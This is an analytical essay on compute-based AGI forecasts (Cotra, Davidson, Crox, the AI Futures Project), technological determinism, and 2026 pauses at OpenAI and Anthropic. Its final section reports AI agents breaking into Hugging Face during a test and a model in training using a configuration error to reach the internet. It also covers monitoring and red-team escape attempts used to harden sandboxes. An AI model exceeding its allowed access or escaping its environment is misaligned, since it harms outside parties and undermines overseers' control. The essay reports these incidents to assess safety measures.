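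Matching the brain's speed also turned out to be easier than writing a human-level program. A common estimate is that a human-level AI would need about 10^16 operations a second to run. Ten Nvidia H100 chips can do that at peak speed, and in 2024 they cost about $300,000. Many firms could have bought them, but nobody had a human-level program to run on them.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report known as Biological Anchors, the researcher Ajeya Cotra asked instead how much compute it would take to train such a program. She was forecasting "transformative AI", though others have used her method for AGI. As the blogger Scott Alexander explained in a 2022 essay also called *Biological Anchors*, Cotra started with a model that needs 10^16 operations a second to run. If each parameter accounts for about ten of those operations, the model has about 10^15 parameters.

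The next step is to estimate how much training a model of that size needs. The Chinchilla rule of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, published two years after Cotra's report, implies that the model would need about 2 × 10^16 tokens and 10^32 FLOP. But a model gets feedback at once when it predicts the next token, whereas learning to plan may require it to act for much longer before anyone can tell whether it did well. Training takes 3,600 times as much compute if each example lasts an hour instead of a second, and about 32 million times as much if it lasts a year.

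Cotra therefore calculated several versions of the brain anchor with different horizons. She added other anchors, including one based on all the computation that animals' brains performed during evolution, then took a weighted average of them all. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reports that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

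To get a date, Cotra compared the threshold with the effective compute that developers were likely to have. She estimated that compute from how much they would spend, how much computation a dollar would buy and how quickly algorithms would improve. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the number of years to the threshold is the logarithm of the factor by which it must still grow, divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

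Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Alexander estimates that the threshold is roughly twelve orders of magnitude higher, which would put it near 10^35 FLOP. Cotra's median date was about 2050. By 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040, and Alexander thinks she has probably moved it earlier since. He points out that her original model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the current median.

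### What the growth estimate missed

Tom Davidson extended Cotra's method in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He defined the threshold as the compute enough to train AGI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020. He also estimated how much more effective compute is needed to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. As developers cross that gap, their AI systems take over more of the research, so progress accelerates. Davidson's model gave a median date of about 2040, or 2043 according to Alexander.

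In 2025 John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model, replacing its assumptions with Epoch AI's newer data. Alexander uses it to find the error in both models:

| Yearly growth factor | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8 (implied by the other two) | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 21.6 years at 3.6 times a year and 11.7 years at 10.7 times a year. Correcting only the algorithmic estimate would have reduced the first figure to about 13 years, and correcting only physical compute would have reduced it to about 18. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation, and most of the error came from algorithms.

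The figure of 3.6 for the yearly growth the two models expected is doubtful, because Alexander gives the same number for the actual growth in physical compute. Crox puts the growth of effective compute in Davidson's original model at about 2.5 times a year, which also fits Cotra's forecast better. Starting in 2020, compute growing 2.5 times a year would increase by twelve orders of magnitude by 2050, her median, while at 3.6 times a year it would do so by about 2042. The match is only approximate because growth in these models was not constant. In Davidson's, growth in physical compute slowed sharply after about 2029. If 2.5 is right, both models underestimated physical compute by more than Alexander suggests, and algorithms account for nearly 60% of the gap on a logarithmic scale instead of more than 75%.

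Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She also cited programs that solve scheduling and planning problems, whose running time on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. A colleague read an older study of six fields as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months.

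Cotra then assumed slower progress than the image study had found. Researchers can work directly on improving a narrow test score, but they could not yet do that for a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Growth of 1.3 times a year corresponds to a halving time of about 32 months, twice the image study's 16 months. Using the 16-month figure would have shortened the 21.6-year wait only to about 18 years. Her adjustment made the forecast worse, but the larger problem was that the best evidence available in 2020 came from image recognition.

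Calling 1.3 an error also assumes that the true rate is close to 3. Whitfill's rough correction for selection bias would put it at about 1.13, lower than Cotra's figure. Twelve orders of magnitude would then take nearly 20 years, even with Epoch AI's number for physical compute. The sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues derived from test scores would reduce this to nine years. The report card shows which assumption matters most, but it can't establish the right value.

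### Two early critics

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even an extremely expensive way of creating intelligence becomes affordable. Nostalgebraist also argued that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers and had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model.

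Alexander replies that Moore's law is only one of many background assumptions and that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law fails. He accepts the broader criticism that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist's main point is stronger if AGI is far away. The chips for Llama 3.1's training run were worth about $480 million in 2024. If spending on a single run kept growing by a factor of 2.8 each year, it would pass $1 trillion in about 2031 and could hardly keep growing that fast for long afterwards. Further progress toward the threshold would then depend mainly on cheaper chips and better algorithms.

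Two years after Cotra's report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the related criticism that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed, and this guess proved correct. He also objected that the model used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices, instead of ranges that could change over time. A wide range for algorithmic progress would have made early dates more likely, even with the same median.

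Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, rejected the whole method because he didn't trust the anchors and expected some new approach to make them irrelevant. In 1900 nobody could have built a working aeroplane at any price, and by 1920 many people could, so a forecast based on how much engine power a dollar bought would have missed what mattered. He also argued that AGI would probably come before 2050, because if deep learning (training large neural networks, as developers do now) took that long to produce it, researchers would have decades to find something better.

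Alexander writes that no such replacement had appeared by 2026. Measured progress had changed pace only twice. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew, and time horizons began growing faster around 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models. He thinks the second change was too small to matter much over twelve orders of magnitude. But he accepts Yudkowsky's either-or argument for earlier dates, because deep learning itself has advanced faster than Cotra's model implied.

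A 2026 response to Alexander argued that reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. Each earlier GPT generation used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of the improvement came from using more computation for each answer, which Cotra's model did not include. One reply was that this may have been a one-time gain worth about two years of progress, because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

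The rejoinder also objected to averaging the anchors. Averaging rough estimates helps when each is wrong by a modest amount, because some of the errors cancel out, but not when the estimates are unrelated to the quantity being estimated. Most of the computation in the evolutionary anchor comes from nematodes (tiny worms), and it is hard to see why the number of worms that have ever lived should affect how much compute AGI needs.

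The size of an anchor matters less than this criticism suggests, since a tenfold error in the threshold changes the date by only about a year if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. The objection about reasoning models is more serious, because if developers can replace some training compute with compute spent running the model, no single amount of training compute marks the arrival of AGI. A defender of Cotra's method can count this substitution as algorithmic progress, but only after seeing how much it helped. Almost any new approach would fit the model in hindsight this way, so the model's fit with developments so far is weak evidence against Yudkowsky.

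### A threshold based on current systems

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. He doesn't mention that Crox also lowered the model's compute requirement for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms.

Crox estimated the lower threshold by working forwards from existing systems. He assumed that the best models of late 2024 had about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute and could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% would take six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so Crox added the portion left between 2.5% and 100%. He acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to support with data and considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. His most aggressive scenario, with 10% and a smaller remaining gap, has AI automating all tasks by the end of 2026. His most conservative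 scenario, which also assumes much slower growth, reaches that point in the mid-2030s.

The lower threshold moved the date more than the faster growth did. Faster growth alone brought full automation forward from Davidson's 2040 to late 2034, and the lower threshold then brought it to late 2028. In the opposite order, the lower threshold alone moved it to 2032, and faster growth then brought it forward another three or four years. Crox's headline date of about 2030 also allows for slower compute growth and other scenarios.

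The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model drops the comparison with the brain altogether and uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute AI systems need. It first extends the trend to an "automated coder", a system that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. Forecasters have to guess what time horizon such a system would have. The model then adjusts the path for slower growth in compute and labour, for AI systems speeding up research, and for the possibility that successive doublings of the horizon get easier or harder.

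After coding, the next stage of the model covers what the group calls research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from their results. Automated coding makes experiments faster to set up, but a company still has limited compute for running them, and better taste yields more progress from each one. The model runs until AI systems match the best human researcher and, in some simulations, go on to far surpass people at nearly all cognitive tasks. This could take months, or progress could stall until more compute arrives, depending largely on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In most simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress towards AGI.

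Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, got a median of late 2030 when he ran it with his own settings. He moved his personal forecast to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. His 80% interval runs from mid-2027 to 2085. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had an intuition that full automation of coding was no more than five years away, which conflicted with the model. He gave the model more weight, though he said he didn't trust it very much either.

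### The shape of the curve

The AI Futures Project expects time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, even without AI speeding up research. It argues that some future system will outperform people on tasks of any length. Such a system would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve must reach infinity by the time it arrives. The group's model also lets users choose exponential or slower growth.

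Suppose the time horizon is now one working week, the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and each doubling after that takes 10% less time than the one before. Adding up the endless series of doublings gives a finite total:

3.6 + 3.6 × 0.9 + 3.6 × 0.9² + … = 3.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 36 months

The horizon would become infinite after three years. With ordinary exponential growth, it would double ten times in those three years and reach about 20 years of full-time work. The date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on its starting length, so it would still be three years away if current systems could manage only one-minute tasks.

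Current measurements can hardly distinguish the two curves. Three doublings take 10.8 months on the ordinary exponential and 9.8 months on the accelerating one, and uncertainty in METR's measurements could easily hide that one-month difference. The choice between the curves therefore depends mostly on the argument about infinity, which supports acceleration at some point but doesn't show that it has begun or how strong it will be.

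Critics of the group's models have also objected that the recent speed-up in METR's data may have a temporary cause. Developers had used little reinforcement learning on language models before 2024, so they could increase it quickly at first. If that explains the speed-up, the speed-up is no reason to expect each later doubling to take less time. Another objection is that forecasters may count the speed-up twice, once as evidence that AI is accelerating research and again as evidence that the curve itself bends upwards.

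For nearer thresholds, the arrival date depends less on the shape of the curve than on what a measured horizon means in practice. Alexander reports the group's guess that AI systems would need horizons of a few weeks to a few months to seriously speed up their own development. If the horizon METR measures starts at one working week and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach three months of work in about 13 months. If success on a company's own tasks lags METR's measure by 15 months, as OpenAI's figures roughly suggest, AI systems would reach the three-month horizon on those tasks in early 2029.

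### Growth or threshold

The same division shows how much each assumption can change the date. This table gives the number of years from GPT-3, in 2020, to three possible thresholds:

| Effective compute needed | Growth of 2.5 times a year | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^31 FLOP | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| 10^35 FLOP | 30 | 22 | 12 |
| 10^39 FLOP | 40 | 29 | 16 |

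The arrival date depends less on the threshold when compute grows quickly. If two estimates of the threshold differ by eight orders of magnitude, the arrival dates they imply differ by about 20 years at the slowest growth rate in the table and by fewer than eight at the fastest. Slower growth in compute would therefore make arrival dates both later and more uncertain.

In current forecasts, though, arrival dates depend more on the choice of threshold than on the trend in physical compute. Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and computing prices fairly well but still reached dates that now look too late, and Crox's recalculation depended more on a new threshold than on faster growth. The AI Futures Project has replaced an assumption about brains with assumptions about how to interpret test results, which at least come from AI systems. But changes to its model between April and December 2025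 moved its median date for fully automated coding three to five years later, mainly because the group modelled AI's contribution to research differently and less because of new data.

Sarma and colleagues note that compute-based forecasts now centre on the 2030s, and they recommend that independent researchers test how sensitive these models are to their assumptions. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because several use the same growth rates from Epoch AI. Extrapolation can also produce a date from almost any fast-growing quantity. The AI Futures Project extrapolated AI companies' revenue from about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gives this calculation some weight, but admits that nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

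## Whether competition and physical limits fix the path of technology

Forecasts that use compute growth to predict when AI capabilities will arrive assume that developers will keep building more capable systems. Barnett and colleagues argue that they will, because inventions depend on one another and competition forces people to adopt the useful ones. On this view, people can hasten or delay full automation but can't prevent it.

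### The case for a fixed path

Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before learning to generate it. People did not choose these dependencies, and Barnett and colleagues conclude from this that nature largely sets the order in which inventors discover technologies.

They also argue that inventors tend to find a technology soon after it becomes possible. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Whole societies have also developed in similar ways. When Hernán Cortés met the Aztecs in 1519, they had irrigation, cities on a grid, money and a bureaucracy that collected taxes, although they had developed separately from Europe for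 more than 10,000 years.

Competition makes it hard to refuse a useful technology. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Barnett and his co-authors expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them because it is easier to scale. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms unattended.

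For example, Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. They don't show their calculation, but the date is plausible. GPT-4 took about half as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, so 8,000 H100s could have trained it in 72 days. Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, is about a third as fast, so roughly 25,000 of them could have done the same.

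Two years is a short wait in the history of technology, but AI time horizons grow about a hundredfold in that time if they double every 3.6 months. Knowing that inventions follow within two years of becoming possible would therefore be little help in predicting what AI systems can do at a particular date. One example is also too few to show how long the wait usually is.

### The same invention, at another time or in other hands

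Different inventors can arrive at the same invention, but when they do, what form it takes and who controls it can still vary. The two telephone filings made on the same day are good evidence that the invention and its date did not depend on one person. But Bell got the patent, partly because of the order in which clerks recorded the filings.

The magazine Asterisk describes a database of more than 1,550 technologies and over 1,700 links between them, and these links support the claim that technologies depend on earlier ones. Weather forecasting, for instance, needed the telegraph, because earlier messages travelled too slowly to keep up with the weather. But some inventions came long after they were possible. Hourglasses need blown glass, which people were making about 2,000 years ago, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. By then Europeans already had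 mechanical clocks. The database's creator doesn't think anyone can use it to predict the next big technology.

Lists of simultaneous discoveries also leave out ideas that were possible but never occurred to anyone, so they make invention look more reliable than it was.

Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, collects cases that don't fit the pattern. Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. (Drago has a commercial interest in the question, as Barnett and colleagues do. His company, Workshop Labs, develops AI that works on behalf of individual users.)

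Drago's best example is the wheel, which Barnett and colleagues list among the inventions that distant civilisations share. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. This supports the view that people converge on inventions, but it also shows that a society can have an idea and make little use of it. Some historians think the Aztecs had no carts because they lacked suitable animals. He replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows and that the Incas had llamas, though this doesn't establish that carts would have been worth the effort.

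Convergence also looks stronger when the outcome is described vaguely. Another critic of the essay points out that the Spanish and the Aztecs both had cities and armies, but only the Spanish had a seafaring empire. Anyone trying to predict in 1500 which society would rule Mexico needed to know about that difference.

Keller makes a similar point about the British Empire in *Water Above the Ocean*. Keller thinks the colonies would all have become independent eventually, because a small country could not keep paying to run a distant empire. But the United States broke away quickly, Canada and Australia took over power gradually, and in India the change displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. The countries that emerged were very different. In the same way, a prediction that machines will one day do all the work could be right and still leave open whether people will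 have five years or fifty to prepare, and who will own the machines.

### Whether anyone can refuse

Opposition nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, but Barnett and colleagues argue that this was easy because coal, oil and gas could do the same job at a similar cost. They consider nuclear weapons a better test of whether people can reject a technology, since nothing else is nearly as destructive, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. But while competition pushed states to acquire these weapons, it left them choices about how many to keep and whether to use them. The world now has fewer warheads than at the peak of the Cold War, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

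Drago objects that the essay narrows its claim. It first describes technologies in general as appearing once their prerequisites exist, but later says that efforts to stop a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. If the only way to recognise an overwhelming advantage is to see whether people adopted the technology, no example could count against the claim. To test it fairly, someone would have to judge the advantage before knowing what people did.

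Policy can also create substitutes that make it easier to refuse a harmful technology. Solar and wind power could not compete with fossil fuels at first, and governments subsidised them until they became cheap enough. If a harmful technology has no good alternative today, that may be partly because nobody has paid to develop one.

Human cloning is harder for the essay to explain. Barnett and colleagues argue that one generation is too short a test and that cloning would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. A critic disagrees because a country could clone its greatest mathematicians. I think the essay is right that any advantage would come slowly, since the clones would need twenty years or more to grow up. It is harder to dismiss the critic's other point, that if people could delay advanced AI for as long as they have delayed cloning, they would have a generation to learn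 how to make it safe, even if it were inevitable in the end.

Controls can also determine who has a technology without preventing it. China kept silk production from spreading westwards for at least three hundred years after the Silk Road opened, although foreigners had strong reasons to want it. People along the route could buy silk, but only China and some of its eastern neighbours could make it.

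### Determinism at different scales

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in 2015 that technological determinism is a family of claims. Some are about whether technology develops independently of what people want, and others are about how strongly it shapes society. A person can accept one kind and reject the other. Barnett and colleagues mainly argue that technology follows its own course. Keller identifies as a technodeterminist on different grounds, arguing that the way people produce things explains much of how they live. For example, farming with ploughs rewards physical strength, while farming with hoes lets women do more of the valuable work and tends to produce less patriarchal societies. Keller therefore worries about how governments will treat citizens whose labour they no longer need, and thinks the way automation comes about matters a great deal.

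Dafoe also thought that determinists and their critics could both be right at different scales. Most societies that survive end up with similar tools over centuries and across continents, but particular people make choices that matter in a single industry over ten years. *Dilemmas of Determinism* likewise attributes part of a long disagreement between philosophers and historians of technology to the different scales at which they work.

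Dafoe proposed that selection through military and economic competition explains the large-scale pattern. Groups that adopt a technology that makes them richer or stronger can conquer their rivals, outgrow them or lead them to copy it, while groups that refuse it lose influence. Eventually, the technologies in use are the ones that help groups compete, even if nobody wanted that result.

This process needs strong competition and enough time for that competition to harm the groups that refuse to adapt. After its civil wars, Japan went through a long period of isolation in which it got by without keeping up with foreign technology. Drago notes that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states, which he attributes to the absence of the kind of competition that produced states elsewhere. He offers this as evidence against a fixed path, but Dafoe's mechanism would predict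 the same outcome.

AI developers compete hard, and market pressure seems to have influenced OpenAI's decisions about GPT-5 within months. But only a few firms can train the largest models, so they would find it easier to agree than thousands of firms would. Some of them paused part of their training in 2026 despite the competition. Critics of the essay also point out that the ability to coordinate can change. If governments or firms get better at making agreements and checking that others keep them, the pressure to adopt every advantage will weaken.

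### What a bicycle is for

Where competition is weaker, other factors determine which design is adopted. The best-known account of how this happens is Pinch and Bijker's 1984 article *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, which uses the bicycle as an example. In the late nineteenth century, many different machines had an equal claim to be called bicycles. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* describes the method for explaining why one of them prevailed. A researcher first shows that people understood the object in different ways, then finds out how they came to agree, and finally relates that agreement to the wider society.

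Young men enjoyed the bicycle for sport and showing off, while women and older men wanted a safe way to get around (summarised in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2022). A high front wheel made a bicycle fast but dangerous, so whether it was a good design depended on the rider.

The air-filled tyre helped to settle the disagreement between people who wanted a safe bicycle and people who wanted a fast one, because it let one machine be both. Its makers offered it as a way to reduce vibration, which didn't interest racing cyclists until riders who used it began winning races. Pinch and Bijker treat this as a change in the problem the tyre was meant to solve, from reducing vibration to increasing speed. It also shows a limit to interpretation, because the racers changed their minds when they saw which bicycle was faster.

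The dispute about AI and work is similar, since developers can present the same language model as a tool for programmers or as a replacement for them. If enough customers settle on one use, developers will design later models for it. But on this account, the outcome depends partly on which groups have influence. Few firms can afford to train leading models, so their interpretation carries more weight than that of the people whose jobs are at stake.

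### When an early lead decides

Even when people agree about what a technology is for, chance may determine which version they adopt. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies technologies that become more valuable as more people use them. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges. A railway benefits from using the same gauge as the lines it connects with, so a common gauge is more attractive than a rare one.

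Suppose people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A by 2 units and the other half prefer B by 2 units. Each earlier adopter makes a technology worth 0.5 units more to everyone. Someone who prefers A compares:

value of A = 2 + 0.5 × number of earlier A adopters

value of B = 0.5 × number of earlier B adopters

B is worth more to this person when half its lead is greater than 2, so they switch once B leads by more than four adopters. When B is five ahead, everyone chooses it, its lead keeps growing, and A never recovers. The same happens in reverse if A gets five ahead.

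The winner depends on the order in which people arrive. If each new person is equally likely to prefer A or B, the lead moves up or down by one at random until it reaches five on either side, which takes 25 people on average. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, but if the first three people prefer B, its chance rises to 80%. A forecaster who knew everyone's preferences without knowing the order of arrival couldn't predict the winner at the start, but would be certain of it once one side was five ahead.

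This result depends on adoption making a technology more attractive. When adoption makes a technology less attractive, perhaps because users compete for a scarce material, a large lead drives people to the alternative. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* shows that the market then never locks in to one technology, and that its starting point has no lasting effect on average market shares.

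The winning technology can also be worse for everyone. Suppose each adopter adds 0.6 units to A instead of 0.5, but B already has 100 users and A has only 10. The next person will choose B even if they prefer A, because B is worth 50 units to them and A only 8. If all 110 users had chosen A, even those who prefer B would get 66 units each, compared with 57 if all had chosen B.

Correcting such a mistake becomes more expensive the longer people wait. With the original numbers, a government would need to pay each person who prefers A just over 0.5 units to choose it again if B were five ahead, and more than 48 if B were 100 ahead. Arthur found that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily change the outcome, and that expectations can make lock-in worse, since people may choose what they expect others to choose.

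However, the model also partly supports Barnett and colleagues. If everyone preferred A by 2 units from the beginning, nobody would adopt B unless something else gave it a head start. If they preferred A by 50 units, B would need a head start of more than 100 adopters. Chance matters most when the alternatives are similar or when the better one arrives late, and the essay is about technologies far better than the alternatives. Barnett and colleagues still have to show that AI that replaces workers has such an advantage over AI that assists them.

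### The hardware lottery

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is not better than its rivals. Researchers had developed the main method for training neural networks by the 1980s, but the networks did not dominate image recognition until after 2012, when AlexNet's developers trained it on graphics chips designed for video games.

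Success then reinforced itself, much as in Arthur's model. Nvidia adapted its chips for neural networks, programmers wrote software for them, and researchers had good reason to choose designs that ran well on those chips. Transformers keep such chips busy during training because they can process many tokens at once, which LSTMs can't. A new design that needs a different kind of chip may have to compete with designs that benefit from all this work before anyone finds out how good it could be.

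The transformer probably had a real advantage, which this kind of luck with hardware then made larger. Gundlach and colleagues measured its advantage over LSTMs in operations instead of hours, so a better fit with the hardware can't directly explain that result. But researchers have spent years tuning transformers, which is the kind of benefit that early adopters give to later ones.

Lock-in makes extrapolation more reliable, because progress over the next few years should resemble the last few while developers keep using similar chips and networks. But scaling laws only describe designs that somebody has trained at scale, so they can't show what researchers would have achieved with other hardware or when a different design might overtake the current one.

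Drago hopes to use the same kind of process to favour AI that assists people. Solar panels became cheap as manufacturers made more of them, and he thinks assistive AI could improve in a similar way. It has more potential customers, because there are more workers than employers, and companies that sell to individuals can often change their products faster. He also warns that if employers automate too many jobs first, the people who would have paid for assistive tools will have less money to spend, and automation's lead may become permanent.

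I doubt that assistive and automating AI are separate enough for this to work as well as it did for solar power. A model that becomes better at helping a programmer may also become better at doing the job alone, whereas buying solar panels doesn't improve coal plants. Revenue from assistive products can also pay for research on automation. The two sides disagree about how large automation's basic advantage is and how much each kind of AI gains from wider use, and neither side has measured these.

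### From invention to adoption

Even if competition fixed what developers invent, people would still have to put it to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions set the pace of this step however capable AI becomes. They distinguish inventing new methods, developing products, adoption by users and the slower diffusion of a technology through the economy. Diffusion takes time because organisations have to change how they work. When American factories switched to electricity, their owners gained little from replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. Most of the benefit came after they rearranged the building, the machines and the work.

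Competition does not always reward the fastest adopter. A hospital that adopts an unreliable diagnostic system may harm patients and lose money, while a more cautious rival learns from the first hospital's mistakes. In fields where mistakes can do such harm, better test scores will not speed up adoption much until somebody has shown that the system is safe in practice.

The usual reply is that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024. People had adopted it faster than personal computers or the internet, counting from the first mass-market product of each. At work, though, they had adopted it only about as fast as personal computers. Narayanan and Kapoor add that most people used AI rarely, so it assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.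 These figures are now two years old and predate capable agents.

A more serious challenge to their view is that AI could eventually fit into organisations as they are. Factory owners had to reorganise their factories to make good use of motors, but an employer might give an AI agent the same accounts and instructions as a remote worker, which would avoid much of the reorganisation. Licensing rules, legal liability and the need to check the agent's work would remain, and current agents still fail often enough to make checking expensive.

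Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is therefore stronger for medicine than for software, where firms can test much of the output automatically and undo many mistakes. Competition should shorten the delay wherever adoption is clearly profitable, but perhaps not by much. American factory owners competed with one another and still took decades to make good use of electricity.

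## How firms, investors and governments have changed the pace

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work, OpenAI twice, although competition between such close rivals should have pushed both to keep training at full speed. These pauses, along with decisions by investors and governments, help test the claim that restraint can only delay AI. A decision is good evidence if it reduced a particular input, progress then slowed, and nothing else explains the slowdown equally well. Few decisions so far meet all three conditions.

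### How much a halt can cost

METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, or 122 days. Suppose a halt of d days stops all progress, which then resumes at its old rate:

horizon as a share of its trend = 2^(−d/122)

If the horizon doubles every four months, a two-week halt leaves it 8% below trend, and a one-year halt skips three doublings, leaving it at one-eighth of trend. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the two-week halt leaves it about 9% below trend and the one-year halt leaves it at about one-tenth of trend.

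This calculation assumes that experiments and data preparation stop along with training. It also assumes that the developer can't make up lost time, although new chips keep arriving during a halt and could let the developer resume with larger runs. The calculation covers only one developer, whose rivals may carry on.

An 8% shortfall is too small to detect by comparing test scores before and after a two-week pause, since METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Estimates of the progress lost to the pauses therefore depend on which work the companies stopped and which they continued.

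### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In its first pause, in August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. During a test, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

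Smaller training runs continued while OpenAI's major frontier run was on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI also stopped its leading models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then checked each job before letting it resume. Many Astra jobs were still waiting when the two weeks ended. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

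The monitoring that OpenAI added could delay the company more than the pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute it covers. If it covered everything the company does, OpenAI would need 20% more chips to do the same work. The company's chip supply grew about 4.4-fold in 2025, and at that rate adding 20% takes six weeks. The real delay is shorter because monitoring covers only part of OpenAI's work, but unlike a pause, monitoring uses chips for as long as the policy lasts.

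The second pause began on 20 September, after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October. This pause was shorter than the first but broader. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it also covered OpenAI's internal use of its leading models. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments and repaired the weaknesses they found.

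On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety work was not ready by January.

| Decision | What stopped | Length | Shortfall if all progress had stopped |
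|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | 14 days | 8% |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | 6% |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of the next model | At least 42 days | 21% |

The last column gives an upper limit for halts of these lengths, and the true figure for Anthropic is probably far lower. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a six-week delay in pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but a three-day delay would still leave the horizon less than 2% below trend.

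Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland estimated different things. A company that starts its next large model six weeks late may lose much of its lead in released products. But its researchers can keep testing ideas at smaller scale and improving existing models, so overall progress slows much less. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continued and would make up part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

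Anthropic's other changes may matter more. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. It also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research into more capable models for the first 14 days after training. Lifland estimates that keeping this rule while AI was taking over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

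Amodei wants Congress to require every leading company to wait longer, for 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's model, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The second delay is longer than the wait, presumably because each model would start helping to build its successor late, and the lost time would add up over several generations. The estimates are very uncertain. They also assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous.

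### Other reasons to pause

Outsiders can't easily tell a safety pause from an ordinary delay. When OpenAI announced its August pause, some sceptics suspected it was marketing, while others suggested that laboratories could use safety to excuse disappointing training runs. Liu (2026) describes these doubts in *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, and adds that Altman still expected to release new models soon but said the pause would affect later ones.

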